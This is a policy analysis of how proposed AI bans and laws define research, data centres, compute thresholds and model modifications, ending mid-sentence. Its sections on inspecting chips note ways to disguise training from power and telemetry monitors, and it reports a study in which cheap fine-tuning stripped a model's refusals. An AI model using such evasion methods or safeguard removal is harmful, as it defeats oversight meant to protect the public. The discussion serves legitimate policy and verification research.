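Suppose a bakery and an AI lab use the same coding assistant. The bakery's programmer asks it to fix a slow ordering page, and an engineer at the lab asks it to speed up the code that trains the next model. The two requests might look similar. The Sanders–Casar bill could ban the assistant for both users, because the bill bans systems that can automate AI research. A rule about research can restrict the lab's use of the assistant without restricting the bakery's.

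The table covers the case where SB 27 applies to the lab and the assistant runs on the lab's own new model, which is still in its waiting period.

| Task | MIRI's research rules | SB 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery fixes its ordering page | Not restricted | Not covered |
| Bakery trains a small model to forecast bread sales | Permitted as a specific application | Not covered |
| Bakery's programmer finds a far cheaper way to train general-purpose models | Restricted | Not covered |
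| Lab fixes its payroll page | Not restricted | Unclear |
| Lab greatly speeds up its training code | Restricted | Forbidden during the wait |

SB 27 does not apply to the bakery, because the bill binds only the largest developers. The other text could apply only if the bakery's programmer made a major discovery.

The payroll page is a harder case. As Lifland and colleagues summarise the bill, the lab may use its new model only for training, evaluation, customers, safety and security, which would rule out payroll. But they also describe the forbidden use as automating frontier research, which would not. They call the definition good but somewhat vague, and say it might need to be more specific before anyone could enforce it. If the bill does limit the lab to the listed uses, the lab could not use the new model for its own accounts, even though the bakery could.

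Other work inside the lab would be harder to classify. An engineer might use the model to improve the software that assigns jobs to chips, which would speed up both responses to customers and training runs. The lab would call this maintenance. A regulator would have to check how the lab used the time saved, or else treat all work on such shared software as research.

Scher and colleagues think inspectors can much more easily check whether someone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous research. Training leaves physical traces, such as heavy traffic between chips, but an existing model uses the same chips in the same way whether someone asks it about training code or about bread. SB 27 reduces this problem by limiting the checks to a few companies, though officials would still need to know what thousands of employees did with a model. Under a ban that applied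 to everyone, they would also need to know how ordinary businesses, such as bakeries, used models.

### A short bill against recursive self-improvement

Some legislators want to forbid a narrower activity, recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build a better AI, which then helps build the next one faster. Casar has proposed a short bill against it, in addition to the long one he introduced with Sanders. California's package also includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). This is probably SB 11, which Mowshowitz described as an outright moratorium.

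A short bill banning AI self-improvement is easier for the public to understand and for a legislature to pass quickly. It also targets the process that many supporters of a ban fear most, and contains no rules for customers of existing models. But "self-improvement" could mean almost anything from current practice to something that has never happened. AI companies already use models to write training code, produce training data and grade the answers of newer models. If each of these counts as self-improvement, the ban would stop frontier development as it works today, and it could also apply to a university student who uses an AI assistant to write a training script.

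If the law instead covers only AI that improves itself without human involvement, a company could comply by having an engineer approve each change. The engineer might approve hundreds a day without understanding them. In practice, the approvals would then neither slow the process nor give anyone more control over it.

A drafter could avoid both extremes by setting a measurable limit, such as the share of research compute that AI agents may use. But that would require definitions, reports and someone to check the reports, so the bill would no longer be short. SB 27 needs all three, and even its supporters found half a dozen loopholes or weaknesses in its enforcement.

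### The American pause on gain-of-function research

The United States has already tried to pause research by defining an activity. In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for some "gain-of-function" experiments, which give an organism new or stronger abilities. The pause applied to work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses that officials could reasonably expect to make a virus more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air. Research on viruses found in nature could continue unless the tests were likely to have either effect. The government also asked scientists with existing grants to stop such work voluntarily.

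Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), said in December 2017 that the pause had halted 21 projects and that the agency had since exempted 10 of them. Five were on influenza and five on MERS. The rules allowed an exemption when the head of the funding agency decided the work was urgently needed for public health or national security.

The MERS projects show how a sensible definition covered the wrong research. MERS does not readily make ordinary mice ill, so researchers were adapting the virus to mice so they could test vaccines and drugs. That adaptation makes the virus more harmful to a mammal, which fits the definition, but not necessarily more dangerous to people. The drafters could have written "humans" instead of "mammals", but researchers can't ethically test in people how harmful a modified virus is, so they estimate it using ferrets and other mammals.

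The pause may also have missed research it should have covered. In 2016 the NIH decided that EcoHealth Alliance's experiments on bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology were outside the pause, because it did not expect the altered viruses to become more dangerous. In 2021 the NIH told Congress that, in one experiment, mice infected with an altered virus had become sicker than mice infected with the original. The agency's forecast may still have been reasonable, but the case shows that a rule is hard to apply when it depends on what an experiment will produce. MIRI's test of whether research "would materially advance" towards superintelligence requires the same kind of forecast.

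Nearly half the halted projects eventually got an exception. That is a high error rate if those projects should never have been stopped, but a supporter of the pause could reply that the system worked, since officials stopped everything doubtful and then released what they judged necessary. However, the NIH had only 21 projects to consider, and it had a list of them because it was funding them. AI companies fund most frontier research themselves, and a single company may run thousands of experiments a year. An office that had to review each one would need a very large staff or would delay harmless work.

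In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review of individual proposals. President Trump's executive order of May 2025 brought back a pause with a much wider definition. It suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" on any infectious agent or toxin, while the earlier pause covered only three kinds of virus. The order covers research that could have significant societal consequences and that seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes, such as resistance to useful drugs.

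Because the definition uses the word "achieves", it can cover scientists who produce a listed outcome by accident. Some standard laboratory methods also produce these outcomes. Biologists who study tuberculosis, for example, often grow drug-resistant bacteria to find out how a drug works. Whether the order covers this work depends on how an official judges its possible consequences. By July 2025, the NIH had suspended dozens of studies of disease-causing organisms, including some on tuberculosis, according to press reports.

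## What happens to applications if the ban falls on chips and data centres?

Officials can apply a limit on hardware mostly by counting, whereas a ban on research requires them to judge what an experiment might lead to. AI chips are physical objects that few companies can make. Scher and colleagues note in their draft treaty for MIRI that Nvidia designs the vast majority, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print them. Intelligence agencies could also probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips, although clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

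The same chips train new models and run existing ones, so a government that limits chips also limits applications, unless it checks what each cluster is doing. The Senate's data centre bill would stop new construction, whether for training or for running models, while MIRI's draft would let chips keep running under inspection.

### What the Senate bill counts as an AI data centre

The U.S. Senate's moratorium bill, S. 4214, looks at all the buildings, server racks and other fixed equipment that one company owns or operates on a single site or on connected sites. They form an AI data centre if they pass either of these tests:

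- **Use:** the company uses them "for the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale".
- **Power:** the site can draw more than 20 megawatts, and it either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or has liquid cooling for its hardware.

The word "operation" includes inference, so a data centre that only serves applications is covered. The power test doesn't mention AI. El Capitan, the US government's supercomputer for simulating nuclear weapons, draws about 30 megawatts and has liquid cooling, so on a plain reading the government could not upgrade it.

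The bill does not define "at scale", and neither does the sponsors' summary, *Section by Section*. Some accounts leave the phrase out. The law firm Troutman (2026) describes the bill as a halt on data centres that need 20 megawatts or more, but the bill's use test has no minimum size, so it could also cover small sites.

Existing data centres could keep running under the moratorium, but construction and upgrades could not "commence or proceed", so builders would have to stop work on half-finished sites. The halt would last until Congress passes laws that expressly end it and that prevent job losses from AI, share the industry's wealth with the public, keep new data centres from raising electricity bills or worsening climate change, and let local communities reject a data centre. These conditions are more political than legal, since a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting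 any of them.

One condition for ending the moratorium is a law requiring the federal government to "review and approve artificial intelligence products" before their release. The bill doesn't define a product, and an application such as a search tool built on an AI model could easily count as one. The tool's owner could ignore the moratorium itself but might need federal approval for her next version under the law that ended it.

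### Would a search company's new servers count?

If the owner of the search tool buys answers from a supplier, she does not need to build servers. Her supplier could keep its data centres running but could not add to them.

Suppose instead that she buys two servers, each with eight H100 chips, and puts them in her office. Each server draws about 10 kilowatts, so together they use a thousandth of the power in the 20-megawatt test. Whether they count depends on what "at scale" means. Sixteen chips are very few by industry standards, but at a tenth of their rated speed they could produce about 138,000 answers a day, enough to serve a lot of people. This assumes a model with 100 billion weights that reads 4,000 tokens of documents and writes 1,000 for each answer, which takes about 10^15 operations. A court would probably not call two servers "at scale", but she could not be sure.

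She might rent space in a shared building instead. If the building draws 30 megawatts and has liquid cooling, it is an AI data centre under the power test, even if most tenants use it for payroll. Her servers might not count as part of the landlord's data centre, since that depends on who owns or operates the equipment. But if the landlord had to add power or cooling for them, that would look like an upgrade.

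"Upgrading" has no definition either. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) describes a ban on "the expansion of existing data centers". If upgrading only means expansion, a supplier could replace worn-out chips with faster ones in the same racks, but if it means any improvement, the supplier would have to find identical replacements. AI chips typically last only a few years, so within that time the definition could decide whether capacity grows or shrinks.

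The bill would also ban exports to countries without comparable laws of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or deploying models at scale. Probably no country has such laws today, so a British search company's supplier could not buy new Nvidia servers from the United States either.

### MIRI's limit of 16 chips

Under MIRI's draft, any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s must be in a facility that the government has declared to the treaty's technical body. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, have fast enough connections or work together on a task. Two eight-chip H100 servers are therefore just within the limit, and a third in the same building would exceed it. One eight-chip server of Nvidia's newer B200s has the capacity of about 18 H100s, so a single machine would need monitoring.

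Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because few individuals own that many, at about $500,000 in 2025, and partly because training a large model on so few would take too long. If each chip runs at 40 per cent of its rated 10^15 operations a second:

time = training compute ÷ (16 × 10^15 × 0.4)

The chips would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring of training runs starts, and about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the ban starts. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years because they assume faster 8-bit calculations and 50 per cent utilisation. On either set of assumptions, someone could break the monitoring rule without an inspector seeing the chips, but would need years to break the ban.

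The limit works less well for further training of existing models, which the draft bans above 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen unmonitored chips could reach that in about six months, or in ten weeks on MIRI's assumptions. Scher and colleagues accept that the limit may have to fall to eight chips. An earlier version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, was published to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It says that 16 chips is twice the number the book called clearly safe.

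| Search company's hardware | S. 4214 | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| None; it uses a supplier's model | Not covered, but the supplier cannot expand | Not covered, but inspectors monitor the supplier |
| Two new eight-chip H100 servers in its office | Probably not covered ("at scale") | Within the limit |
| A third server in the same office | Probably not covered ("at scale") | Must be in a declared facility |
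| A new 40-megawatt data centre with liquid cooling | Banned | Allowed under monitoring, if chips are available |

### How inspectors could tell inference from training

In a large training run, the chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the data centre's power use rises and falls regularly. Inference doesn't produce this pattern, because requests from users arrive at irregular times.

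An inspector could look for the rhythm with a meter on the building's power supply. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated this and detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. Training could be disguised, but in small-scale tests the most effective method required roughly two to four times as much computation. The study used no measurements from a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm can also set off the detector.

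Sensors inside the chips give more detail. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes software that takes nine standard readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Across nine types of Nvidia chip, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy, without slowing the chips down or accessing the model or the data. It was less accurate against some deliberate attempts to disguise training. It also wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of other work as training, so if inspectors checked each chip once a day, a company with 1,000 chips that only ran models could expect about 30 false alarms daily.

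Inspectors could instead record a company's permitted work and flag anything that looks different. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested this on one chip running a small model. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the main test, usually within seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 1,000 chips would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day, but an estimate based on one false alarm is unreliable.

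Scher and colleagues suggest that a treaty could also make training impractical by requiring slow cables between chips, because current training methods need much faster connections than inference does. But slow cables might also delay answers from models that are too big for one server and have to be split across servers. DeepSeek-V3's weights, for example, take up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each, while an eight-chip H100 server has 640 gigabytes of memory.

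None of these methods is ready to enforce a treaty. Rahman and Tajdari's results depend on tamper-resistant hardware that nobody has yet built into these chips. Without it, an owner could send inspectors false readings. Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take two to five years, and would rely on on-site inspectors until then. Detecting training also doesn't prove a violation. If the search company trained its small ranking model on monitored chips, the run could set off an alarm even though it would be far below any of the draft's limits.

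### What monitoring would cost a company that only runs models

The draft would let companies keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. A company with a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger data centre and use it remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this too burdensome, since cloud customers already use chips remotely. The move would be a bigger change for a hospital or law firm that bought its own chips so that its files would never leave the building.

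Small clusters would have to move because inspectors would cost too much relative to the price of the chips. Two inspectors on salaries of $200,000 would cost more than half the price of a 24-chip cluster every year, but about 0.01 per cent of the price of a 100,000-chip cluster. The government would also have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip, and a broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

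Recording permitted work would add to the burden, because the company would have to declare everything its chips do. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recording, the monitor flagged all prompt reading as suspicious. A search tool spends much of its time reading documents, so a recording that left out reading would be useless. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes recordings as specific as one model at one precision on 128 chips, and leaves open whether the same model would look similar on 16 chips. A company that changed its model every month might need inspectors to return every month.

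The effect on users' privacy depends on how inspectors check what a company's chips are doing. Power readings reveal very little about what users ask. But inspectors could also check a company's declaration by rerunning the work it describes. To repeat a search tool's work exactly, they would need its users' questions, some of which will be about illnesses or lawsuits. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to see only what they need, but leave the details for later.

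If the technical body can't verify what a cluster is doing, the owner must switch it off. Barnett warns that if governments distrust the monitoring, they might demand to see every workload or disconnect their chips altogether, which would end the economic benefits of inference. An application could then go offline even if neither its owner nor its supplier had broken any rule.

### Growth and prices

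S. 4214 limits how many chips a company can install but not what it does with them, so frontier training could continue in existing data centres. Suppose a supplier has 100,000 chips and uses 60,000 to serve customers and 40,000 to train models. If demand doubled, it would need 120,000 chips for customers alone. Even if it stopped training, it would have to raise prices, ration access or switch to smaller models. If it kept training, it would have to take these measures sooner.

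MIRI's draft would have the opposite effect at first. It bans large training runs, so the supplier could use most of the 40,000 training chips to serve up to two-thirds more customers. Prices might even fall. Later growth would be slower, because the treaty's Executive Council could limit chip production to replacements and "modest expansion". The draft also restricts the design of more efficient chips, one of the main ways to make answers cheaper so far.

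As a ban on frontier AI, S. 4214 therefore covers both too little and too much. It would let companies train stronger models on the chips they already have, and it would stop a search company from building a data centre even if the company never trained a model there.

### How sponsors and critics see the trade-off

The sponsors of S. 4214 call it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, and Sanders argues that Congress is far behind in understanding the technology. The AI Infrastructure Coalition, an industry group, calls the bill a "moratorium on the American economy", according to Techstrong.it's *Sanders, AOC Propose National Freeze on Data Center Construction*. The title of Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* makes a different objection. The sponsors could answer that the bill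 requires oversight, since the moratorium ends only when Congress legislates. But if Congress fails to agree, the moratorium would continue and applications would have no protection from its effects.

Many of the bill's supporters worry less about superintelligence than about other problems, such as electricity prices. Techstrong.it reports that a single AI data centre can use as much electricity as 100,000 households. The load on the grid is the same whether the chips train models or answer questions, so supporters who want cheaper electricity have reason to want the bill to cover data centres that run applications.

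This concern has brought a moratorium on data centres support from both parties. In November 2026, Hawley called for one (Newsweek, *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*, 2026), and leading House Democrats did the same days later (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Hawley and Blumenthal's narrower bill, the GRID Act, would require data centres to have their own power source so that households don't pay for them. The bill could make running a model more expensive, but a search company could still build data centres.

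Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips or ending chip production, which would give other countries more time to respond if one country broke the treaty. They decided against both because they think inspectors can track chips and check their use, so the world can keep the benefits of current AI. If the monitoring proved unreliable, their draft treaty would require owners to switch the chips off.

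## When does building on an existing model count as developing one?

A ban on developing frontier models has to specify when building on an existing model counts as development. Downstream developers, the people and companies that build on a model trained by someone else, do work that ranges from writing instructions for the model to running further training that costs millions of dollars. Counting all of this work as development would extend the ban to nearly every AI application, but if none of it counted, a company could keep improving last year's best model.

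### From prompting to reinforcement learning

The simplest method is prompting, which means writing instructions for the model. Retrieval, which the search tool uses, adds relevant documents to the prompt, so the model can answer questions about a court ruling that was issued after its training ended. Tool use lets the model call other software, such as a calculator or a web browser. Agent software runs the model in a loop, so it can plan, act, check the result and try again. None of these methods changes the model's weights.

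Better prompts, tools and agent software can make a finished model more capable. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed these and other cheap improvements, and estimated how much more training compute would have raised test scores by the same amount. Most techniques were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some to increasing it more than twentyfold. On the right task, then, good software without any further training could make a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the Sanders–Casar bill's limit for its pause.

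Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as a law firm's past contracts. A popular shortcut called LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of extra weights that work alongside them. The result behaves much like an ordinary fine-tuned model, but a law that covered only changes to the original weights would miss it.

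Distillation changes the student model's weights but not the teacher's. The two models can belong to different companies, and the student's developer may never have had a copy of the teacher.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, also changes the model's weights. On a large scale, it can transform what a model is able to do. DeepSeek used it to turn DeepSeek-V3 into the reasoning model R1. In an early version of R1, reinforcement learning alone raised the share of correct answers on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from about 16 per cent to more than 70 per cent.

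### Europe's rule of one third

Lawmakers have already had to decide which of these methods makes someone a developer when writing laws that regulate AI models without banning them. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. The Act allows for other companies modifying such a model but does not specify when doing so makes them providers too.

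The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address when building on an existing model counts as developing one, which had been left unspecified. They don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

The guidelines use two compute thresholds. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", though its provider can try to rebut this. The provider of a model with systemic risk must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

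A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Training the smallest Llama 3 model took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so a company modifying it would have to use more than 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP to count as a provider under this test.

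The Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same amount of text takes more compute. With 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, a company could train the smallest Llama 3 model on another five trillion tokens, but the largest on only about 100 billion. A fixed limit would therefore be much stricter for people who modify large models. Under the one-third rule, the limit for both models is about five trillion tokens.

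Many companies don't publish their training compute. If the modifier cannot find out the original figure or estimate it, the limit becomes a third of whichever threshold applies to the original model:

- **Original has systemic risk:** a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- **Other general-purpose models:** a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

This fallback treats the original as if it were only just above the threshold, so a modifier who doesn't know the figure, for instance because the supplier keeps it secret, usually gets a stricter limit. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Someone who knew that could use up to 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP to modify it, but someone who didn't could use only a fiftieth of that.

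Even when a modification is large enough to count as developing a model, the modifier usually has limited duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the modifier has to document only its own changes and the new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the extra safety duties. The guidelines say that few modifications may currently be large enough, and describe the rule as "primarily forward-looking".

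The rule can produce odd results. Suppose three companies modify a model in turn, each using 30 per cent of the original model's training compute. Together they add 90 per cent, but on a plain reading none of them becomes a provider. A company can also become a provider without doing any training. If a developer has clearly ruled out the use of its model in Europe, and a start-up sells a product there that is built on the model, the start-up counts as the model's provider.

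When a customer fine-tunes a model through a supplier's website or programming interface, it can also be unclear which of them has modified the model. The customer chooses the examples, but the supplier does the training and keeps the weights. The European Commission would decide case by case, and says that control over the weights may be an important factor. That factor would usually favour treating the supplier as the one who modified the model.

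### California's vetoed bill and its successor

California's legislature tried a fixed compute threshold in SB 1047, which it passed in 2024. At the committee stage, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The final version also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million.

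For a model trained with just over 10^26 operations, the fine-tuning limit was 30 per cent of the original compute, close to Europe's limit of one third. For a model trained with as much compute as Grok 4, it would have been only 6 per cent.

The bill called a model fine-tuned below that limit a "derivative" and left much of the responsibility for it with the original developer. The developer would have had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Critics objected that no company could take responsibility for what strangers did with weights it had published. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing, among other things, that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered.

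The state's current law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and is much milder. It requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) notes that the law sets no particular standards.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". A company therefore cannot stay under the limit by dividing the work into stages. If it trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, it has built a frontier model.

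The rule is less clear when different companies carry out the stages. The law binds a "frontier developer", a person who has trained a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to do it. This most naturally means that a firm fine-tuning someone else's model counts only its own compute, but the sentence on how to count includes "the original training run" without specifying whose. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's guide to New York's similar law, advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether they are covered.

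Under SB 53, a company that gets this question wrong fails to file a report and could be fined up to $1 million. The answer would matter far more under a ban. If the Sanders–Casar pause, which has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, counted the original training run regardless of who did it, nobody could fine-tune the largest Llama 3 model even briefly, because that model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If the pause counted only the new training, a company could add almost 10^25 FLOP to the strongest open model available.

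SB 53 places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers have to publish a full plan for managing catastrophic risks, while smaller ones publish only a short report on each model. A start-up with a billion dollars from investors but no revenue could therefore spend about $140 million renting chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP and still count as small.

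### New York drops its rule on distilled models

New York's *Responsible AI safety and education (RAISE) act* (New York State Senate, 2025) originally counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if its training compute cost more than $5 million. At $2.50 an hour for an H100 running at half its rated speed, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a twenty-fifth of the ordinary threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

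The clause had gaps. It applied only to "supervised" training, in which the student learns to copy examples, so a developer might have avoided it by using the teacher to score the student's work in reinforcement learning. The student also had to have "similar or equivalent capabilities", which leaves room for dispute over how similar the two models must be. The Act's duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute to train frontier models, so a start-up that spent $6 million distilling a rival's model would have had no duties, even though it would have owned a frontier model.

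Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaces the old definitions with California's, including the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million revenue test. Under the new definitions, a distilled model counts only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations, which few small models will reach.

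As Cooley points out, the amendments also removed a clause that came closer to a ban. It prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Large developers now mainly have to publish and report information, but they also have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before building, releasing or running a frontier model in the state.

Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

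The European Commission takes a middle position on distillation. It doesn't count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total, but for the 10^25 FLOP threshold, a developer normally has to count the compute used to generate private training data, including data it discarded. If a teacher generates 100 answers and the student is trained on the best ten, all 100 count. This compute is still small relative to the threshold, since a teacher with 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10^21 FLOP to generate ten billion tokens.

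### Why MIRI's draft has a separate limit for old models

MIRI's draft treaty (Scher et al.) would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. It counts any training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training, even if that training otherwise resembles ordinary pre-training.

The limit on modifications is lower than the main limit because dozens of existing models already exceed the main one, and the weights of many are public. Inspectors cannot stop people from running models they have already downloaded, but they could stop large modifications. Without a separate limit, a company could add another 10^24 FLOP to a model that was already at the frontier, which is ten times what the lower limit allows.

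The draft does not restrict prompting. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes anything that leaves a trained model's parameters unchanged, and it lists prompting as an example. Retrieval and agent software also seem to fall outside the definition, for the same reason.

Europe's limit rises with the size of the original model, whereas MIRI's is fixed at 10^23 FLOP. That is 14 per cent of the compute used to train the smallest Llama 3 model, but only about a quarter of 1 per cent for the largest. The fixed limit suits the purpose of MIRI's draft, since its drafters least want anyone to improve the strongest models.

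The limit applies to each training run, but the draft does not define when one run ends and the next begins. A developer could stay under the limit by training a model, saving it, and resuming the next day as a new run. Inspectors would probably notice if each run took more than 10^22 FLOP, since they have to approve runs of that size, but they might not notice a series of smaller ones. California's wording avoids this problem by adding up the compute used in every stage of training.

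### Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens

Suppose a law firm downloads the smallest Llama 3 model and fine-tunes it on one billion tokens of contracts and memos, roughly as much text as 8,000 novels. This takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^9, or 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP, by the usual formula. A single H100 running at half its rated speed would finish in about 27 hours and cost about $67 to rent. With LoRA, the firm would need about a third less compute.

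| Threshold | FLOP | How many times larger than the firm's run |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft: monitoring starts | 10^22 | 200 |
| EU: modifier becomes provider, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | 700 |
| MIRI's draft: limit on post-training | 10^23 | 2,000 |
| EU: general-purpose model | 10^23 | 2,000 |
| EU: modifier becomes provider, original compute known | 2.4 × 10^23 | 5,000 |
| EU: presumed systemic risk | 10^25 | 200,000 |
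| SB 1047 (vetoed): fine-tuning | 3 × 10^25 | 600,000 |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act: frontier model | 10^26 | 2 million |

The firm is far below all of these thresholds. Even if it fine-tuned a model that used a trillion weights for each token, the run would take 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is still below the level at which inspectors would get involved under MIRI's proposal.

These comparisons count only the firm's own training. If a law also counted the original training run, the total would round to 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP with or without the firm's contribution. Whether the firm was covered would then depend entirely on which model it had downloaded.

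A definition based on what a system can do could also cover the firm, however little compute the firm used. The September summary of the Sanders–Casar bill, for example, includes systems that "can easily be modified" to become superintelligent.

### Cheap training can still add a dangerous ability

High thresholds for post-training protect ordinary developers, but they rest on the often mistaken assumption that a small amount of training makes a small difference. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, and the model then complied with most of the harmful requests they tried. The training mostly stopped the model from refusing, and probably taught it little about chemistry or hacking.

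A small amount of training can also improve a model's performance on hard problems. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 problems with worked reasoning taken from one of Google's models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, about half as much as the law firm's run. The model's score on 30 problems from the AIME, a school mathematics competition, rose from 27 to 50 per cent. With so few problems, the exact gain is uncertain. Skill at school mathematics is not dangerous, but nothing about the method limits it to mathematics.

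In a larger example, DeepSeek reported using about 147,000 chip-hours to train R1 from V3. Even if the chips had run at full speed throughout, the training would have used 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half the European limit for modifying V3. Another company doing the same work would therefore not have met the Commission's compute test for a provider, even though the training greatly improved the model's mathematical ability. But even at 40 per cent of full speed, the training would still have used about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, twice what MIRI's draft allows.

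A common reply is that cheap training mostly draws out abilities the model already gained from expensive training. If that is right, the law can exempt developers who do only the cheap training and require the original developer to test for what that training might unlock. The original RAISE Act took this approach by requiring large developers to describe how they tested whether a model could be modified, or used to create another frontier model, in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendments repealed that requirement.

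The European Commission reasons similarly. It holds those who make large modifications to a model responsible partly because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such extensive training will change the model's systemic risk. This implies that the provider should foresee what smaller changes might do.

In *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, a response to a draft of California's report on frontier AI policy, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) distinguish rules that only require paperwork from rules meant to prevent a particular use or risk. Under the first kind, one set of documents can cover a model and all closely related models. The second kind may have to extend to derivatives and distilled models, or it could become ineffective. A ban is a rule of the second kind, so a drafter who copied SB 53's thresholds into one would be using numbers suited to a much less demanding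 purpose. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may become seriously dangerous and that another law might then be needed.

Making the original developer responsible also works badly for models that are already public, because the developer can no longer test them before release or recall every copy. Scher and colleagues worry that a future method might make a small amount of fine-tuning much more effective, and that governments could have little warning of it.

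They could lower the limit on post-training, but it would have to fall from 10^23 FLOP to about 2 × 10^19 to cover a run like Muennighoff's. The law firm would then need permission to train a model on its own contracts. Someone else could use the same amount of compute to train the same model on papers about dangerous viruses, and the limit would apply equally to both runs because it does not depend on their data or purpose.

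## Can a ban exempt narrow tools by their type or purpose?

To treat the law firm and the virus project differently, a legislature has to consider what people build and why. It can do this by writing exemptions into a ban. A list of tool types would exempt anything that counts as, say, a navigation system or a search engine. A test of intended purpose would depend on what the developer built the system to do, whether or not the drafters had thought of that kind of tool. A safe harbour, or grandfather clause, would protect systems already in use when the law took effect.

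Officials can exempt tools by listing product types or by judging the developer's purpose, but the product or the purpose can change after they grant the exemption. A safe harbour depends instead on a date, which is usually easy to prove.

### A list with search engines on it

The fullest list is in the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a model bill published in April 2024 by the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group. The bill had no sponsor in Congress when Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* criticised it that year. It would have required permits for frontier models rather than banning them, but anyone who trained a high-risk model after the new federal agency had refused a permit could have gone to prison for 10 to 25 years.

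Mowshowitz went through the bill section by section. It divides AI systems into four tiers:

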